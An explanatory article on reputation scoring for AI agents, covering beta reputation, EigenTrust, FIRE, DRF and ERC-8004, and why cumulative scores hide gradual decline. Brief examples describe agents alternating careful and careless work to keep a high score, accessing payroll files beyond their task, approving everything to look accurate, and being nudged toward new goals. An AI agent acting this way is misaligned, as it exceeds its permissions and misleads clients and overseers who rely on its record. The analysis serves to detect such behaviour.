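# Reputation Systems for Autonomous Agents and Gradual Behavioural Change

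## What a reputation system does and what counts as gradual change

A reputation system combines reports on how members of a network or market have behaved into scores that strangers can check before dealing with one another. On eBay, for example, buyers rate sellers, and later buyers read the ratings before sending money. Computer scientists have worked on reputation systems for software since the 1990s. This work has become more pressing with AI agents, which are programs that act for someone with some independence and now mostly run on large language models. These agents buy services and hand parts of a job to other agents, often ones their owners have never heard of.

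An agent can change after it has earned its score. If it suddenly gets much worse, clients complain and the score falls. If it gets worse gradually, a long good record can keep the score high well after the agent has stopped deserving it, and some changes never affect the score.

### From identity to decision

Suppose an agent checks invoices for small firms. A client sends it a supplier's bill and the matching purchase order. The agent compares the amounts, the tax and the bank details, then answers "pay" or "hold".

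A score for this agent first needs an identity, a lasting name to which reports can attach. Without one, a firm that got a bad answer on Tuesday cannot warn the firm that calls on Wednesday. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that a name or a wallet address is not enough, and that an identity should also bind the agent to its operator, its model or software version, the tasks it may perform and the evidence of its past behaviour. The score also needs an interaction, here one invoice, followed by feedback, which is a single report on how the interaction went. Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru, in *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems*, classify feedback by source. The source is manual when a bookkeeper gives the agent four stars, and automatic when accounting software records whether the payment reached the right account. Reports can also arrive second-hand, from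 parties who pass on what others saw.

Aggregation combines the reports into a single value. In the simplest rule that Hoffman and colleagues describe, each good report counts +1, each bad one counts −1, and the reputation is the sum. Other systems give a yes or no, or a value on a continuous scale. A central company can then store the result and send it to the people who need it, or the participants can do this themselves, each holding part of the records.

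In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework for handing tasks to agents, reputation scores help to choose which agent gets a task and determine how much it may do on its own and how closely it is monitored. An agent with a poor score would face caps on the value of its transactions and mandatory oversight, while one with a high score would work with little intervention. The paper uses "reputation" for the public record and "trust" for the private threshold that each client sets, so an agent with an excellent record may still fall short for a high-stakes task. For the invoice agent, a high score might mean that clients let it release payments up to some limit without a human signature. If that score is outdated, clients give the agent more freedom than it merits and also reduce the checks that might have exposed the problem.

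### What A2A and MCP leave open

Much of this is unnecessary inside one company, because the people who run the invoice agent can read its instructions, see which model it uses and go through its logs. A client in another company usually cannot do any of that.

Two protocols dominate discussion of how such agents connect. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardises how an agent reaches tools and data. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) covers how agents find one another, exchange messages and follow a task to completion. An agent on A2A publishes an AgentCard, which describes its skills and where to send requests. Wibowo and Polyzos (2026) point out in *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* that A2A supports opaque execution, in which agents work together without revealing their internal logic or memory. This suits firms with trade secrets, but the client sees only an agent's card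 and its answers.

MCP and A2A define how parties communicate but leave it to the applications built on them to decide whom to trust (Xiong, Li and colleagues, *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, 2026). Ethereum's *ERC-8004* cites this gap as its motive and proposes a standard for recording agents' identities, and feedback about them, on a blockchain. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026) distinguishes the three by the question each addresses: what an agent can do (MCP), which agent handles a given task (A2A), and which agents others can trust (ERC-8004).

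An AgentCard can't fill the gap because it is an advertisement. Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, examined the fields in MCP tools and A2A cards and found that they fully describe how to call a skill but have no place to state how often the skill gives a correct result, what evidence supports that claim or when the claim expires. A careful invoice checker and a careless one can therefore publish the same card. The Agentic AI Foundation advises developers to treat a fetched card as untrusted input, since an attacker can copy a trusted card and change only the address, and it recommends signatures to guard against this. A signature shows who issued the card's claims, but Hu and Rong (2025) point out in *Inter-Agent Trust Models* that even a signed card fetched over a secure channel leaves the truth of its contents unverified.

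This can produce what George Akerlof called a "market for lemons", in which buyers who cannot tell good from bad pay only for average quality, good sellers find the price too low and leave, and the average falls further. Mittal applies this to agents. If clients place the same moderate trust in every agent that lists a skill, an operator who pays for better models and more testing earns nothing extra for it. Losses also compound when agents delegate to one another. If three agents in a row each get their part right 85 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, the final answer is right about 61 per cent of the time. Mittal relies on economic reasoning and makes no new measurements, so how far this has happened in real agent markets is a separate question. The remedy that concerns reputation is to keep a record of results that later clients can read, which gives operators a financial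 reason to be reliable.

### Prediction and deterrence

"Memory" covers two jobs, and they fail in different ways.

One function of a reputation system is to inform. Some uncertainty is about what a party already is or offers. In an example from *Reputation Feedback and Trust in Online Platforms*, an Airbnb host lists a defective flat without mentioning the defect. A record of past guests' experiences lets the next guest predict what the flat will be like. On this view a score is a forecast, and Hoffman and colleagues measure the success of a whole reputation system by how accurately its scores predict the quality of future interactions. *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence* (2014) separates informing agents from improving their behaviour even more strictly. Its trust model is meant to tell good agents from bad ones and is not directly meant to make agents behave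 well.

The other job of a reputation system is to deter cheating when one party cannot be sure how the other will behave after they agree to a deal, a problem economists call moral hazard. Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2004), in *How Effective Are Electronic Reputation Mechanisms?*, describe online feedback mainly as a way to reduce moral hazard among strangers. Sellers stay honest because cheating would lose them future sales. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) applies this argument to AI agents and finds that a better reputation also raises what an agent could gain from a single betrayal, because it brings the agent more business. Future earnings alone are therefore not always enough to keep an agent honest, and financial penalties may have to make up the difference.

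Gradual change can defeat the first job, forecasting, even when nobody decides to cheat. Suppose the invoice agent's operator moves it to a cheaper model that misreads foreign tax codes a little more often, while suppliers adopt invoice layouts that the model handles badly. The agent still answers with the same confidence, but its score no longer predicts its performance well. Deterrence does little here, because the threat of lost business only influences choices and nobody chose the decline. At most, it can give the operator a reason to keep testing, provided that the score falls soon enough for the operator to lose business over it.

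### Four ways for the invoice agent to change

Say that the agent has handled several thousand invoices and errs on 2 in every 100.

Suppose an operator installs a faulty update on an agent that processes invoices, and from that day the agent makes errors on 30 of every 100. This abrupt change harms clients, but it is easy to notice because within a few dozen invoices they have far more to complain about than usual. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026) simulated agents that picked partners and recorded whether each call succeeded. The system caught 95 per cent of the agents that flipped their behaviour within the simulated period, and it caught the rest in longer runs. This is encouraging for abrupt change, but it does not show how well the system would detect an agent that changed by the same amount over thousands of interactions.

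The error rate could instead rise gradually from 2 per cent, by a fifth of a percentage point with every hundred invoices. After 5,000 invoices it would be 12 per cent, six times the starting rate, yet a client who compared each hundred invoices with the next would have seen nothing beyond chance variation. This is gradual drift, in which each step is too small to stand out. Researchers use the word "drift" loosely. Mittal applies it to any change in an agent's true reliability while its advertisement stays the same, including a change that happens overnight when the operator swaps the model.

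Alarms designed for sudden problems also miss gradual drift. Tomašev and colleagues propose "circuit breakers" that immediately cancel an agent's access rights if its reputation score drops suddenly or a detector flags suspicious behaviour. The faulty Monday update might well trigger one. The slow slide would cause no sudden drop, so the agent would keep its access until it fell below the level of trust required by a separate rule in the framework.

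Alternation is a third pattern. The agent checks carefully until its score is high, approves the next fifty invoices almost unread, and then works carefully again until the score recovers. Done deliberately, this is called an on-off attack, but it can also happen unintentionally, for instance if the operator sends work to a weaker model during busy hours. Hoffman and colleagues explain that a system that restores reputation slowly resists alternation better, but the same severity shuts out newcomers and honest participants who had a bad spell, such as a peer whose network connection failed for a while.

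The last pattern is a rise in rare failures, which hardly changes the average. Suppose an agent used to miss a fraudulent change of bank details once in 10,000 invoices and now misses one in 1,000, while its everyday accuracy stays the same. Its share of correct answers falls by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but one forged account number could cost a client a year's profit. A score that counts every invoice equally would barely change, even with honest feedback.

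### Worse work and different conduct

In all four examples, the agent becomes less competent at its job. An agent can also keep doing its job well while its aims or methods change. Hu and Rong describe trust as an expectation of both competence and willingness, and either can change without the other. The invoice agent might give correct answers all year, keep every client content and receive only positive reports, while it starts to open payroll files and supplier contracts that the task does not require.

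*AgentAudit* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents, describes a harmless example of this. An agent that normally goes straight to a flight-booking tool begins to call a weather tool first, for no reason, and still returns the right answer. The framework's Integrity Score compares the steps an agent took with the steps expected of it, and a score of 100 means they match completely. Slow or redundant tool calls also lower the score, so a low score may only indicate waste. A more worrying example comes from *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents* (2026), which looks for increases in data-seeking when someone edits an agent's skills, the files that tell it how to carry out particular tasks. The evidence is still narrow, since it covers one trait tested on 63 public skills from a single repository.

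A change in conduct can also look like competence. If 97 of every 100 invoices are in order, an agent that stops reading them and approves everything will still be right 97 per cent of the time. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), which adds checks to existing benchmarks, therefore tests separately four things that a single accuracy figure would merge: whether the benchmark's own grader reproduces the recorded score, whether the agent did the work behind a passing score, whether its claim of success matches the outcome, and whether the score holds up when the agent repeats the task.

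Hu and Rong warn that another agent could, over a long exchange, nudge a suggestible language model into adopting new goals, and that an agent aligned with its users now may later pursue other objectives. They conclude that trust must be quick to reset or revoke. Their comparison of ways to establish trust also lists slowness to build or change among the weaknesses of reputation.

### A fixed estimate of a moving quantity

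Let r₁ be the invoice agent's chance of handling its first invoice correctly, r₂ its chance on the second, and so on. If all these chances equal one fixed number r, the share of correct answers over 1,000 invoices is a good estimate of r, and more history improves it. If the chances fall along the way, the share estimates the average of r₁ to r₁₀₀₀, but the next client needs to know r₁₀₀₁. More history then makes the estimate steadier but also ties it more firmly to the past. Designers have long known that the parties they score may change, and *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence* gives this as a reason why agents must be able to update their assessments. But a cumulative score weights every past interaction equally, so updating it only adds the latest invoice to the total. The score can therefore be wrong about the agent that answers the next request, even when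 every report is true and the arithmetic is correct.

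## How scores are computed from an agent's history

### The plain average

The simplest score is the share of past interactions that went well. If the invoice agent handled k of n invoices correctly, its score is k/n, so 980 correct invoices out of 1,000 give 0.98. *An integrated trust and reputation model for open multi-agent systems* (Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt, 2006) describes the arithmetic mean as a common way to estimate the next rating an agent will receive.

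eBay instead added up the +1 and −1 ratings from the last six months. A sum rewards volume as well as quality. An agent with 980 correct invoices and 20 errors would score 960, while one with 9,000 correct and 1,000 errors would score 8,000, although it errs five times as often.

The average does not depend on the order of events. If two agents each made 20 errors in 1,000 invoices, one in its first 100 and the other in its last 100, both score 0.98, but the second now gets one invoice in five wrong. Like any cumulative score, the average assumes a constant chance of success. eBay's six-month limit accounts for time only crudely, because a rating counts in full until it expires and then not at all. Huynh and colleagues note that, because all the ratings count equally, a user with a high score can cheat a few times and still have a positive reputation.

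### The beta reputation system

An agent with one correct invoice and no errors has the same average, 1.0, as an agent with a thousand correct invoices and no errors, but a client has much better reason to rely on the second. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) uses a standard statistical method to distinguish the two cases.

Suppose the agent has some fixed but unknown probability p of handling an invoice correctly. Before any reports arrive, the method gives every value of p between 0 and 1 the same weight. This starting assumption is the prior. Each report then shifts the weights. After s successes and f failures, the weight on a given p is proportional to pˢ(1−p)ᶠ, which is a beta distribution with parameters s+1 and f+1. The score is the mean of that distribution:

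score = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

With no history the score is 0.5, and one success raises it to 0.67. Seven successes and one failure give 8/10, or 0.8, where the plain average would be 0.875. The extra terms work like one imaginary success and one imaginary failure at the start of every record. (Jøsang and Ismail call 0.8 the "most likely value", but strictly it is the mean. The curve peaks at 0.875.)

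The imaginary reports have little effect once an agent has a long history. For the agent with 980 correct invoices out of 1,000, the beta score is 0.979, close to the raw rate of 0.98. A longer history also makes the estimate more certain, which narrows the curve. After seven successes and one failure, the curve's standard deviation is about 0.12, so the true p could easily be 0.7 or 0.9. After 700 successes and 100 failures, it is about 0.012, a tenth as large.

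A client can report a transaction as half a success and half a failure, or give a large transaction more weight than a small one. The system merges reports from several clients by adding up their successes and failures, provided that no report is counted twice.

Jøsang and Ismail also weight each report by the reviewer's own reputation. Under their formula, a good report from a reviewer with 1,000 good marks and no bad ones counts as almost one full success. The same report counts as about 0.29 of a success if the reviewer has three good marks and three bad ones, and as zero if the reviewer has no record.

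The basic formula does not account for when outcomes occurred, although Jøsang and Ismail offer an optional forgetting factor for agents that change. Without it, 700 successes followed by 100 failures produce the same curve as 100 failures followed by 700 successes. A narrow curve can be misleading because its width measures how precisely p is estimated, assuming p is constant. For a given share of successes, a longer record always makes the curve narrower, whether or not the agent changed.

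### EigenTrust

Weighting reports by the reviewer's reputation requires scoring the reviewers too, and their scores depend on reports from other reviewers. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina compute all the scores together in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*. They designed the method for file-sharing networks, where strangers download files from one another and some files are fake.

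Each agent i starts with its own experience of agent j and subtracts the unsatisfactory transactions from the satisfactory ones, which gives a balance sᵢⱼ. It replaces any negative balance with zero and divides by the total, so that the trust it gives out adds up to 1:

cᵢⱼ = max(sᵢⱼ, 0) / Σⱼ max(sᵢⱼ, 0)

Without this step, a dishonest agent could give its friends arbitrarily high values. Here is a network of three agents, with each balance followed by its normalised value.

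| Reviewer | Trust in A | Trust in B | Trust in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 8 → 0.8 | 2 → 0.2 |
| B | 5 → 0.5 | – | 5 → 0.5 |
| C | 4 → 1.0 | −2 → 0 | – |

Every agent starts with a score of 1/3. An agent's new score is the sum, over all reviewers, of the trust each reviewer places in it times that reviewer's current score. A receives 0.5 × 1/3 from B and 1.0 × 1/3 from C, which makes 0.50. B gets 0.27 and C gets 0.23. A second round with these new scores gives 0.37 for A, 0.40 for B and 0.23 for C. The changes shrink over further rounds, and the scores settle at about 0.42 for A, 0.33 for B and 0.25 for C. In matrix notation, each round computes t ← Cᵀt, where C is the matrix of normalised trust values and t is the list of scores. The final list is the principal left eigenvector of C, which gives the method its name.

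One can also picture a visitor who walks from agent to agent, choosing each step according to the probabilities in the table. An agent's score is the share of time the visitor spends at that agent.

A group of colluding agents could trap this visitor by trusting only one another. Kamvar and colleagues therefore choose a few pre-trusted peers, for example the network's designers, and send the visitor back to them with some probability a at every step:

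t ← (1 − a)Cᵀt + ap

Here p is a list that divides a total of 1 among the pre-trusted peers and gives everyone else zero. If A is the only pre-trusted peer and a is 0.2, the scores become 0.49, 0.31 and 0.20. If B and C then start to give good marks only to each other, A's score falls to 0.2, the share that the formula reserves for it, and B and C hold the other 0.8 because A still vouches for them. If A's own dealings with both went badly, A would have no positive balances left. The algorithm would then assign A's trust according to p, which lists only A, and B and C would drop to zero. The scores therefore depend heavily on how well the pre-trusted peers judge others.

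In simulations, Kamvar and colleagues set up 63 good peers, three of them pre-trusted, and added malicious peers until they made up 70 per cent of the network. When the malicious peers acted independently, EigenTrust kept fake files to around 10 per cent of downloads. About 5 per cent of downloads would have failed anyway through honest mistakes. This is strong evidence that the method can isolate bad peers, but in the paper's four main threat models each malicious peer follows one fixed policy, so they do not test how the method handles a good peer that gradually gets worse.

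Kamvar and colleagues sum ratings as eBay does, but without its six-month limit, so a rating from years ago counts as much as one from last week. Recomputing the scores more frequently does not help, because each computation starts from cumulative totals that still include the old ratings.

EigenTrust scores are also relative, so two agents with equal scores may both be excellent or both be mediocre, as the paper acknowledges. If B and C had both served A worse, so that A's balances were 4 and 1 instead of 8 and 2, A would still divide its trust 0.8 to 0.2. If all agents declined in proportion, say because they all depend on the same deteriorating model, every score could stay the same.

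### FIRE: direct experience and witness reports

EigenTrust gives each agent one score for the entire network. That is awkward when the same agent serves some clients better than others. In FIRE, a model that Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt (2004), in *FIRE*, introduced and later revised, each client computes its own score from up to four sources:

- Interaction trust comes from the client's own dealings with the agent.
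- Witness reputation comes from other clients. The client asks a few acquaintances, who either send their ratings or refer it to someone more likely to have some.
- Role-based trust comes from rules that the client's owner writes, such as "expect an ordinary seller's goods to be slightly worse than promised".
- Certified reputation comes from signed references that the agent itself collects and presents, much like a job applicant.

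Ratings run from −1 to +1, and FIRE takes a weighted mean of the ratings from each source. The owner sets the weights for role-based trust. For the other sources, a rating's weight is e^(−Δt/λ), where Δt is the rating's age and λ controls how fast the weight falls. An example in the 2006 paper sets λ so that a five-day-old rating counts half as much as one from today. With that setting, if a client rated the invoice agent +1 ten days ago, +1 five days ago and −0.5 today, the weights are 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The weighted mean is 0.25/1.75, or 0.14, compared with an unweighted mean of 0.5.

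FIRE also attaches a reliability between 0 and 1 to each source's result. More ratings raise it, and disagreement among the ratings lowers it. The overall score is another weighted mean, in which each source's weight is its reliability times an importance that the user chooses. Suppose the client's own score of 0.14 has reliability 0.3, the witnesses' score of 0.8 has reliability 0.6, and the user considers both sources equally important. The combined score is (0.3 × 0.14 + 0.6 × 0.8)/0.9, or 0.58, so the witnesses' favourable ratings outweigh the client's recent bad experience.

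FIRE therefore does take time into account, and its formula suits an agent whose recent behaviour is a better guide than its old behaviour. When no new ratings arrive, all the old weights shrink by the same factor, which cancels out of the weighted mean, so an agent with a good but old record keeps its good score. In the 2004 version of FIRE, the number of ratings determines reliability, however old they are. The 2006 version uses the sum of the weights, so reliability falls as the record ages, but a client that looks only at the score would miss this.

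In a simulated market with 100 providers, clients using the 2004 version of FIRE gained about 40 per cent more utility than clients using SPORAS, an earlier centralised system. Huynh and colleagues attribute the advantage to FIRE keeping a client's own experience separate from other clients' reports. Service quality in their simulation fell with distance from the provider, so a report from a nearby client could mislead a distant one.

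References helped newcomers. In the 2006 tests, clients that relied on direct experience needed more than 100 interactions to do reasonably well, and still did worse than clients that had used references for only five interactions. But an agent can choose which references to show, and Huynh and colleagues expect it to show its best. They also assume that everyone reports honestly, which they call unrealistic for open systems.

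### DRF: agents that rate one another

Reputation systems for language-model agents use many of the same components, but the reviewers may also be language models. *DRF* (Lou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework in which several agents work on a task in rounds. Each agent proposes a solution, and in the next round the others rate it, but no agent may rate its own work.

An agent's score for the round, w, is a weighted sum of the ratings it receives, and a reviewer with reputation r has a weight proportional to eʳ. Suppose two reviewers with reputations of 0.8 and 0.2 rate a solution 0.9 and 0.6. If only these two share the weight, their weights are about 0.65 and 0.35, and w is about 0.79. With reputations between 0 and 1, the most reputable reviewer's rating counts at most e (about 2.7) times as much as the least reputable reviewer's.

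The system then compares w with a threshold for the task. If w reaches the threshold, the agent's reputation rises:

new r = r + α × w × (1 − r)

With a threshold of 0.6, an α of 0.1 and a current reputation of 0.5, the score of 0.79 raises the reputation to 0.54. If the score w is below the threshold, the formula subtracts β × w × r from the reputation. Lou and colleagues write that a lower score should cause a larger drop, but the formula as printed does the opposite. With r at 0.8 and β at 0.5, a score of 0.4 lowers the reputation by 0.16, a score of 0.1 lowers it by 0.04, and a score of zero leaves it unchanged. Replacing w with 1 − w would make the formula match the description.

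A core agent chooses the next team based on these reputations, each agent's cost, and how often each agent has already had a turn.

DRF does not track time, but the order of events matters because each round modifies the previous reputation, and the influence of old results gradually fades. An agent whose scores fall from 0.9 to 0.61 still gains reputation in every round, because every score is above the threshold of 0.6. The rule suits agents that are either good enough or not, but it cannot detect a decline that stays above the threshold.

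### AgentReputation: a separate record for each kind of work

All the rules so far can mix different kinds of work into one number, although FIRE keeps separate ratings for aspects such as quality and honesty. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a separate "reputation card" for each kind of task. Its example is two software agents competing to audit a financial contract that handles $10 million. One has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92 per cent success rate, and 10 security tasks that only automated scanners checked. The other has completed 50 debugging tasks at 88 per cent and 30 security audits at 85 per cent, and human experts reviewed those audits.

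A single overall score would favour the agent with 500 debugging tasks. AgentReputation would ignore the debugging cards and compare the agents only on security work, where the rival has more evidence and stronger checks. Each entry on a card records the agent, the task, how it was checked, the outcome, the strength of the check, the time, and any later dispute or penalty. The card's score gives more weight to stronger checks and more recent work.

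Separate cards would give a client a more relevant but much less certain estimate, because each card contains less evidence. If the rival's 30 audits are treated as plain successes and failures, the beta formula gives a standard deviation of about 0.07, compared with 0.01 for the other agent's 500 debugging tasks.

Chishti and colleagues present an untested design. They give no formula for the score, and they list how to measure a check's strength as an open problem. The inputs include time, which allows for agents that change, but they do not say how quickly old evidence should lose weight.

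### ERC-8004: public feedback without a fixed score

ERC-8004 leaves the choice of scoring rule to others. Ethereum's first draft, dated 13 August 2025, said that scoring would probably take place off the blockchain, where specialised services could compete to do it. The standard went live on Ethereum's main network on 29 January 2026, and on two other chains, BNB Smart Chain and Base, a few days later. It defines three registries, which are public records that programs can read and write:

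- The Identity Registry gives each agent a lasting number and links it to a file that describes the agent and its services.
- The Reputation Registry publishes clients' feedback.
- The Validation Registry is for independent checks, in which a validator might repeat a job or verify a cryptographic proof that the agent did it properly.

Xiong and colleagues found no deployment of the Validation Registry on the main networks by 13 May 2026, so client feedback was the working source of evidence about an agent's performance.

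The feedback format has changed since the first draft. That version put only a notice of authorised feedback on the blockchain and kept the rating, which was optional, in a separate file. The agent under review also had to authorise its client in advance. In the deployed version clients post values directly, and the registry refuses feedback from the agent's own owner and operators. Quicknode (2026), a blockchain infrastructure company, lists these fields for each item:

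| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| agentId | The agent under review |
| clientAddress | The reviewer's blockchain address |
| feedbackIndex | A number that distinguishes this client's reports on the agent |
| value, valueDecimals | A whole number, and how many of its digits are decimals |
| tag1, tag2 | Labels for what the value measures (a searchable copy of tag1 appears as indexedTag1) |
| endpoint | The address of the service under review |
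| feedbackURI, feedbackHash | An optional link to a fuller report, and an optional digital fingerprint to reveal alterations |

The fuller report can name the tool or task involved and include proof of payment. The value can represent almost any quantity. In SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide*, a value of 9977 with two decimals means 99.77 per cent uptime, and 560 with no decimals might be a response time in milliseconds or revenue in dollars, depending on the tag.

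Anyone computing a score must therefore decide which values to combine. Quicknode's explorer counts only feedback that clients have not withdrawn, that has a value between 0 and 100, and that carries a tag from a list of score-like tags. Another service could apply different rules to the same feedback and publish a different score for the same agent.

The standard does include a basic summary function. In a code library for it, Docs.rs' *erc8004 0.4.0*, the caller supplies an agent, two tags and a list of reviewers, and gets back a count and a summary value. The list cannot be empty, to guard against floods of fake reviews, so the caller must already know which reviewers to trust. Xiong and colleagues found serious problems with the feedback itself, so it may not be good enough to score.

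ERC-8004's summary function has no input for dates, so a client cannot request only last month's feedback. The feedback fields contain no date, but the fuller report does, and the blockchain preserves the order in which reports arrived, so a scoring service can reconstruct an agent's history. ERC-8004 makes no assumption about whether agents stay the same, so each service makes its own when it decides whether to use the dates.

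## Why a long good record hides a slow decline

A service that ignores the dates on its feedback produces a cumulative score. The more reports this score includes, the less each new one can change it. The score is therefore slow to reflect a decline, and slowest for agents with the longest records, which are often the ones clients rely on most.

### How far one report can move an average

Let A be the average of n reports, each of them 1 for a success or 0 for a failure. When another report x arrives, the new average is

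(nA + x) / (n + 1) = A + (x − A) / (n + 1)

The last term is the entire change in the average. Both x and A lie between 0 and 1, so they differ by at most 1, and a single report can move the average by at most 1/(n + 1). That limit is about one percentage point after 100 reports and about a tenth of a point after 1,000.

The expected effect of a new report also depends on the gap between the agent's average and its current success rate, and gradual drift begins with a tiny gap. Suppose an agent with an average of 98 per cent over 1,000 tasks slips to a true success rate of 97.9 per cent. Its next report lowers the average by an expected 0.001/1,001, or about one ten-thousandth of a percentage point. If the agent stayed at the new rate, the average would eventually approach 97.9 per cent, but it would take another 1,000 tasks for the new behaviour to count for half of the score.

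### A fall from 98 to 78 per cent

Suppose an agent succeeds in 980 of its first 1,000 tasks. Over the next 200 tasks, its chance of success falls by 0.1 percentage points per task, from 98 to 78 per cent, and then stays there. Clients reject any agent that scores below 90 per cent. The calculations below use expected values, so a task with a 97.9 per cent chance of success counts as 0.979 of a success.

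Over the 200 tasks of the fall, the expected number of successes is

200 × 0.98 − 0.001 × (1 + 2 + … + 200) = 196 − 20.1 = 175.9

and the score at the end of the fall is

(980 + 175.9) / 1,200 = 96.3%

The agent now fails 22 tasks in every 100, up from 2, but its score has dropped by less than two points. On a five-star display, the score would have fallen from 4.9 to 4.8.

After m more tasks at 78 per cent, the score is (1,155.9 + 0.78m) / (1,200 + m). It equals 90 per cent when

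1,155.9 + 0.78m = 1,080 + 0.90m

m = 75.9 / 0.12 = 632.5

The score drops below 90 per cent about 833 tasks after the decline begins, including the 200 tasks of the fall itself. The true success rate reaches 90 per cent after 80 tasks, when the score is still 97.7 per cent. Outcomes vary by chance, so an actual agent's score might drop below 90 per cent about a hundred tasks earlier or later.

The good record works like a bank balance. An agent needs 900 successes in 1,000 tasks to score 90 per cent, and this one has 980, so it starts its decline with 80 to spare. The fall uses up about 4 of them, and each later task uses up 0.12. A longer record means a larger balance:

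| Tasks before the decline | Score at the end of the fall | Tasks from the start of the decline until the score is below 90% | Expected failures in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 91.3% | 233 | 31 |
| 1,000 | 96.3% | 833 | 163 |
| 10,000 | 97.8% | 6,833 | 1,483 |

In this example, every three extra tasks of good history delay the crossing by two tasks.

A plain average is slow to reflect abrupt change too. If the agent with 1,000 tasks had dropped straight to 78 per cent, its score would have taken 667 tasks (80/0.12) to cross the threshold. Most of the delay therefore comes from the length of the record. Gradual drift also makes clients less likely to notice the problem by other means before the score reflects it.

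### The assumption of one fixed success rate

The beta formula, with its two imaginary reports, would cross the line after 826 tasks instead of 833. It also gives a measure of uncertainty, which should warn clients but doesn't. A longer record puts the estimate further from the true rate and also gives it a smaller stated uncertainty. At the end of the fall, the beta curve for the agent with 1,000 earlier tasks is centred on 96.2 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 0.55 percentage points. The true rate of 78 per cent is 33 standard deviations lower, so the curve gives it almost no weight. For the agent with only 100 earlier tasks, the curve is centred on 91.0 per cent, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points, and the true rate is 8 standard deviations lower.

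A decline does create some doubt. *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence* defines certainty so that it falls when good and bad outcomes conflict. In the example, the new failures widen the beta curve slightly, raising its standard deviation from 0.45 to 0.55 points. But the curve does not depend on the order of the outcomes, so the extra width does not show that the agent has changed.

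The misplaced confidence arises because the beta formula uses one probability, p, for every task. If each task had its own probability, from p₁ to pₙ, a client could learn very little about pₙ from the first report unless p₁ and pₙ were linked. The formula assumes the strongest possible link, that all the probabilities are equal. Under that assumption, a report from a thousand tasks ago is as informative as the latest one.

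*An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models*, by ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone, shows the effect on a very short record. After five successes and then one failure, the beta model still gives a probability of 0.75 that the next interaction will succeed. The paper compares the model with an agent that switches between two hidden states. In the first state, the agent succeeds 95 per cent of the time and has a 1 per cent chance of switching at each step. In the second, it succeeds 5 per cent of the time and has a 25 per cent chance of switching back. The agent spends about 96 per cent of its time in the first state over a long history, so its cumulative score settles near its true average of 91.5 per cent, which is slightly too low for the first state and far too high for the second.

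In *HMM-based Trust Model*, ElSalamouny, Sassone and Nielsen consider the assumption that behaviour is fixed to be the major limitation of beta trust models. They say several other systems share it, including TRAVOS and SECURE. *Bernoulli CUSUM and Bayes-Optimal Detection Ceilings for Trust Fraud* (2026) extends the criticism to EigenTrust. Designers can add a decay factor or a change detector, but they have to do so deliberately.

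### Cut-offs and rankings

Clients often act on a score only when it passes a threshold. *SAFEFLOW* (2025), a protocol that controls what information agents may see and influence, computes a beta-style score and promotes an agent once the score exceeds a threshold such as 0.98. An agent at 0.999 and an agent at 0.981 both qualify, although the second fails 19 times as often. One of the routing rules in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* accepts any agent with a score of at least 0.5, provided the system has enough confidence in the score. Under that rule, an agent could fall from 99 per cent to 51 per cent and remain eligible for work. The threshold would hide this decline even if the score were perfectly up to date, so this problem adds to the one caused by lag.

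A stricter threshold catches the decline sooner. With a threshold of 97 per cent, the agent with 1,000 earlier tasks would fall below it after about 152 tasks of decline instead of 833. But its true success rate would already be down to 83 per cent by then, and the threshold would always have excluded a competitor with a steady success rate of 96 per cent.

Rankings have a similar weakness, because the leader keeps its place until its score falls below the next agent's. Suppose the declining agent has one rival, which succeeds 95 per cent of the time and has a score of 95 per cent. After 30 tasks of decline, the two are equally good. But the declining agent's score stays above 95 per cent until task 294, so a client who always chooses the agent with the higher score picks the worse one more than 260 times in a row.

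### More work and less checking

A high score brings an agent more work. Another routing rule in the community-memory simulations makes an agent's chance of being chosen proportional to its score. If software grades every task automatically, more work means more reports, and a declining agent's score will cross the threshold in fewer days. But the agent in the example will still fail about 163 tasks first. Clients who trust it may also give it larger jobs, so that each failure does more harm.

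There is less evidence of a decline when people have to find the errors themselves, because they tend to watch a system less closely once it has worked well for a while. Psychologists call this automation complacency, which *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes as an operator monitoring an automated system less often than is appropriate, with worse performance as a result.

Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, studied complacency in a flight simulation with 24 adults. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while software watched four gauges and corrected malfunctions. Sixteen malfunctions occurred in every ten-minute block, and the participants had to catch those the software missed. For one group, the software's reliability stayed constant, at either 87.5 or 56.25 per cent. For the other, it alternated between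 these two levels from block to block. The alternating group was soon catching more than 80 per cent of the malfunctions the software missed, while the constant group's detection rate stayed low. In the last 20 minutes, the researchers turned off the software's monitoring. The constant group then improved but still caught fewer malfunctions than the alternating group.

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) report that people using software to monitor gauges for malfunctions caught fewer of its failures when its reliability was constant than when it varied. Whether the constant level was high or low made no significant difference. Consistency seems to have made people stop looking, even when the software missed nearly half of the malfunctions. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes, and it vanished when watching the gauges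 was the only task. This is discouraging for delegation, since clients hand work to agents so that they can do something else. Experience may not protect them either. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review, concludes that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it.

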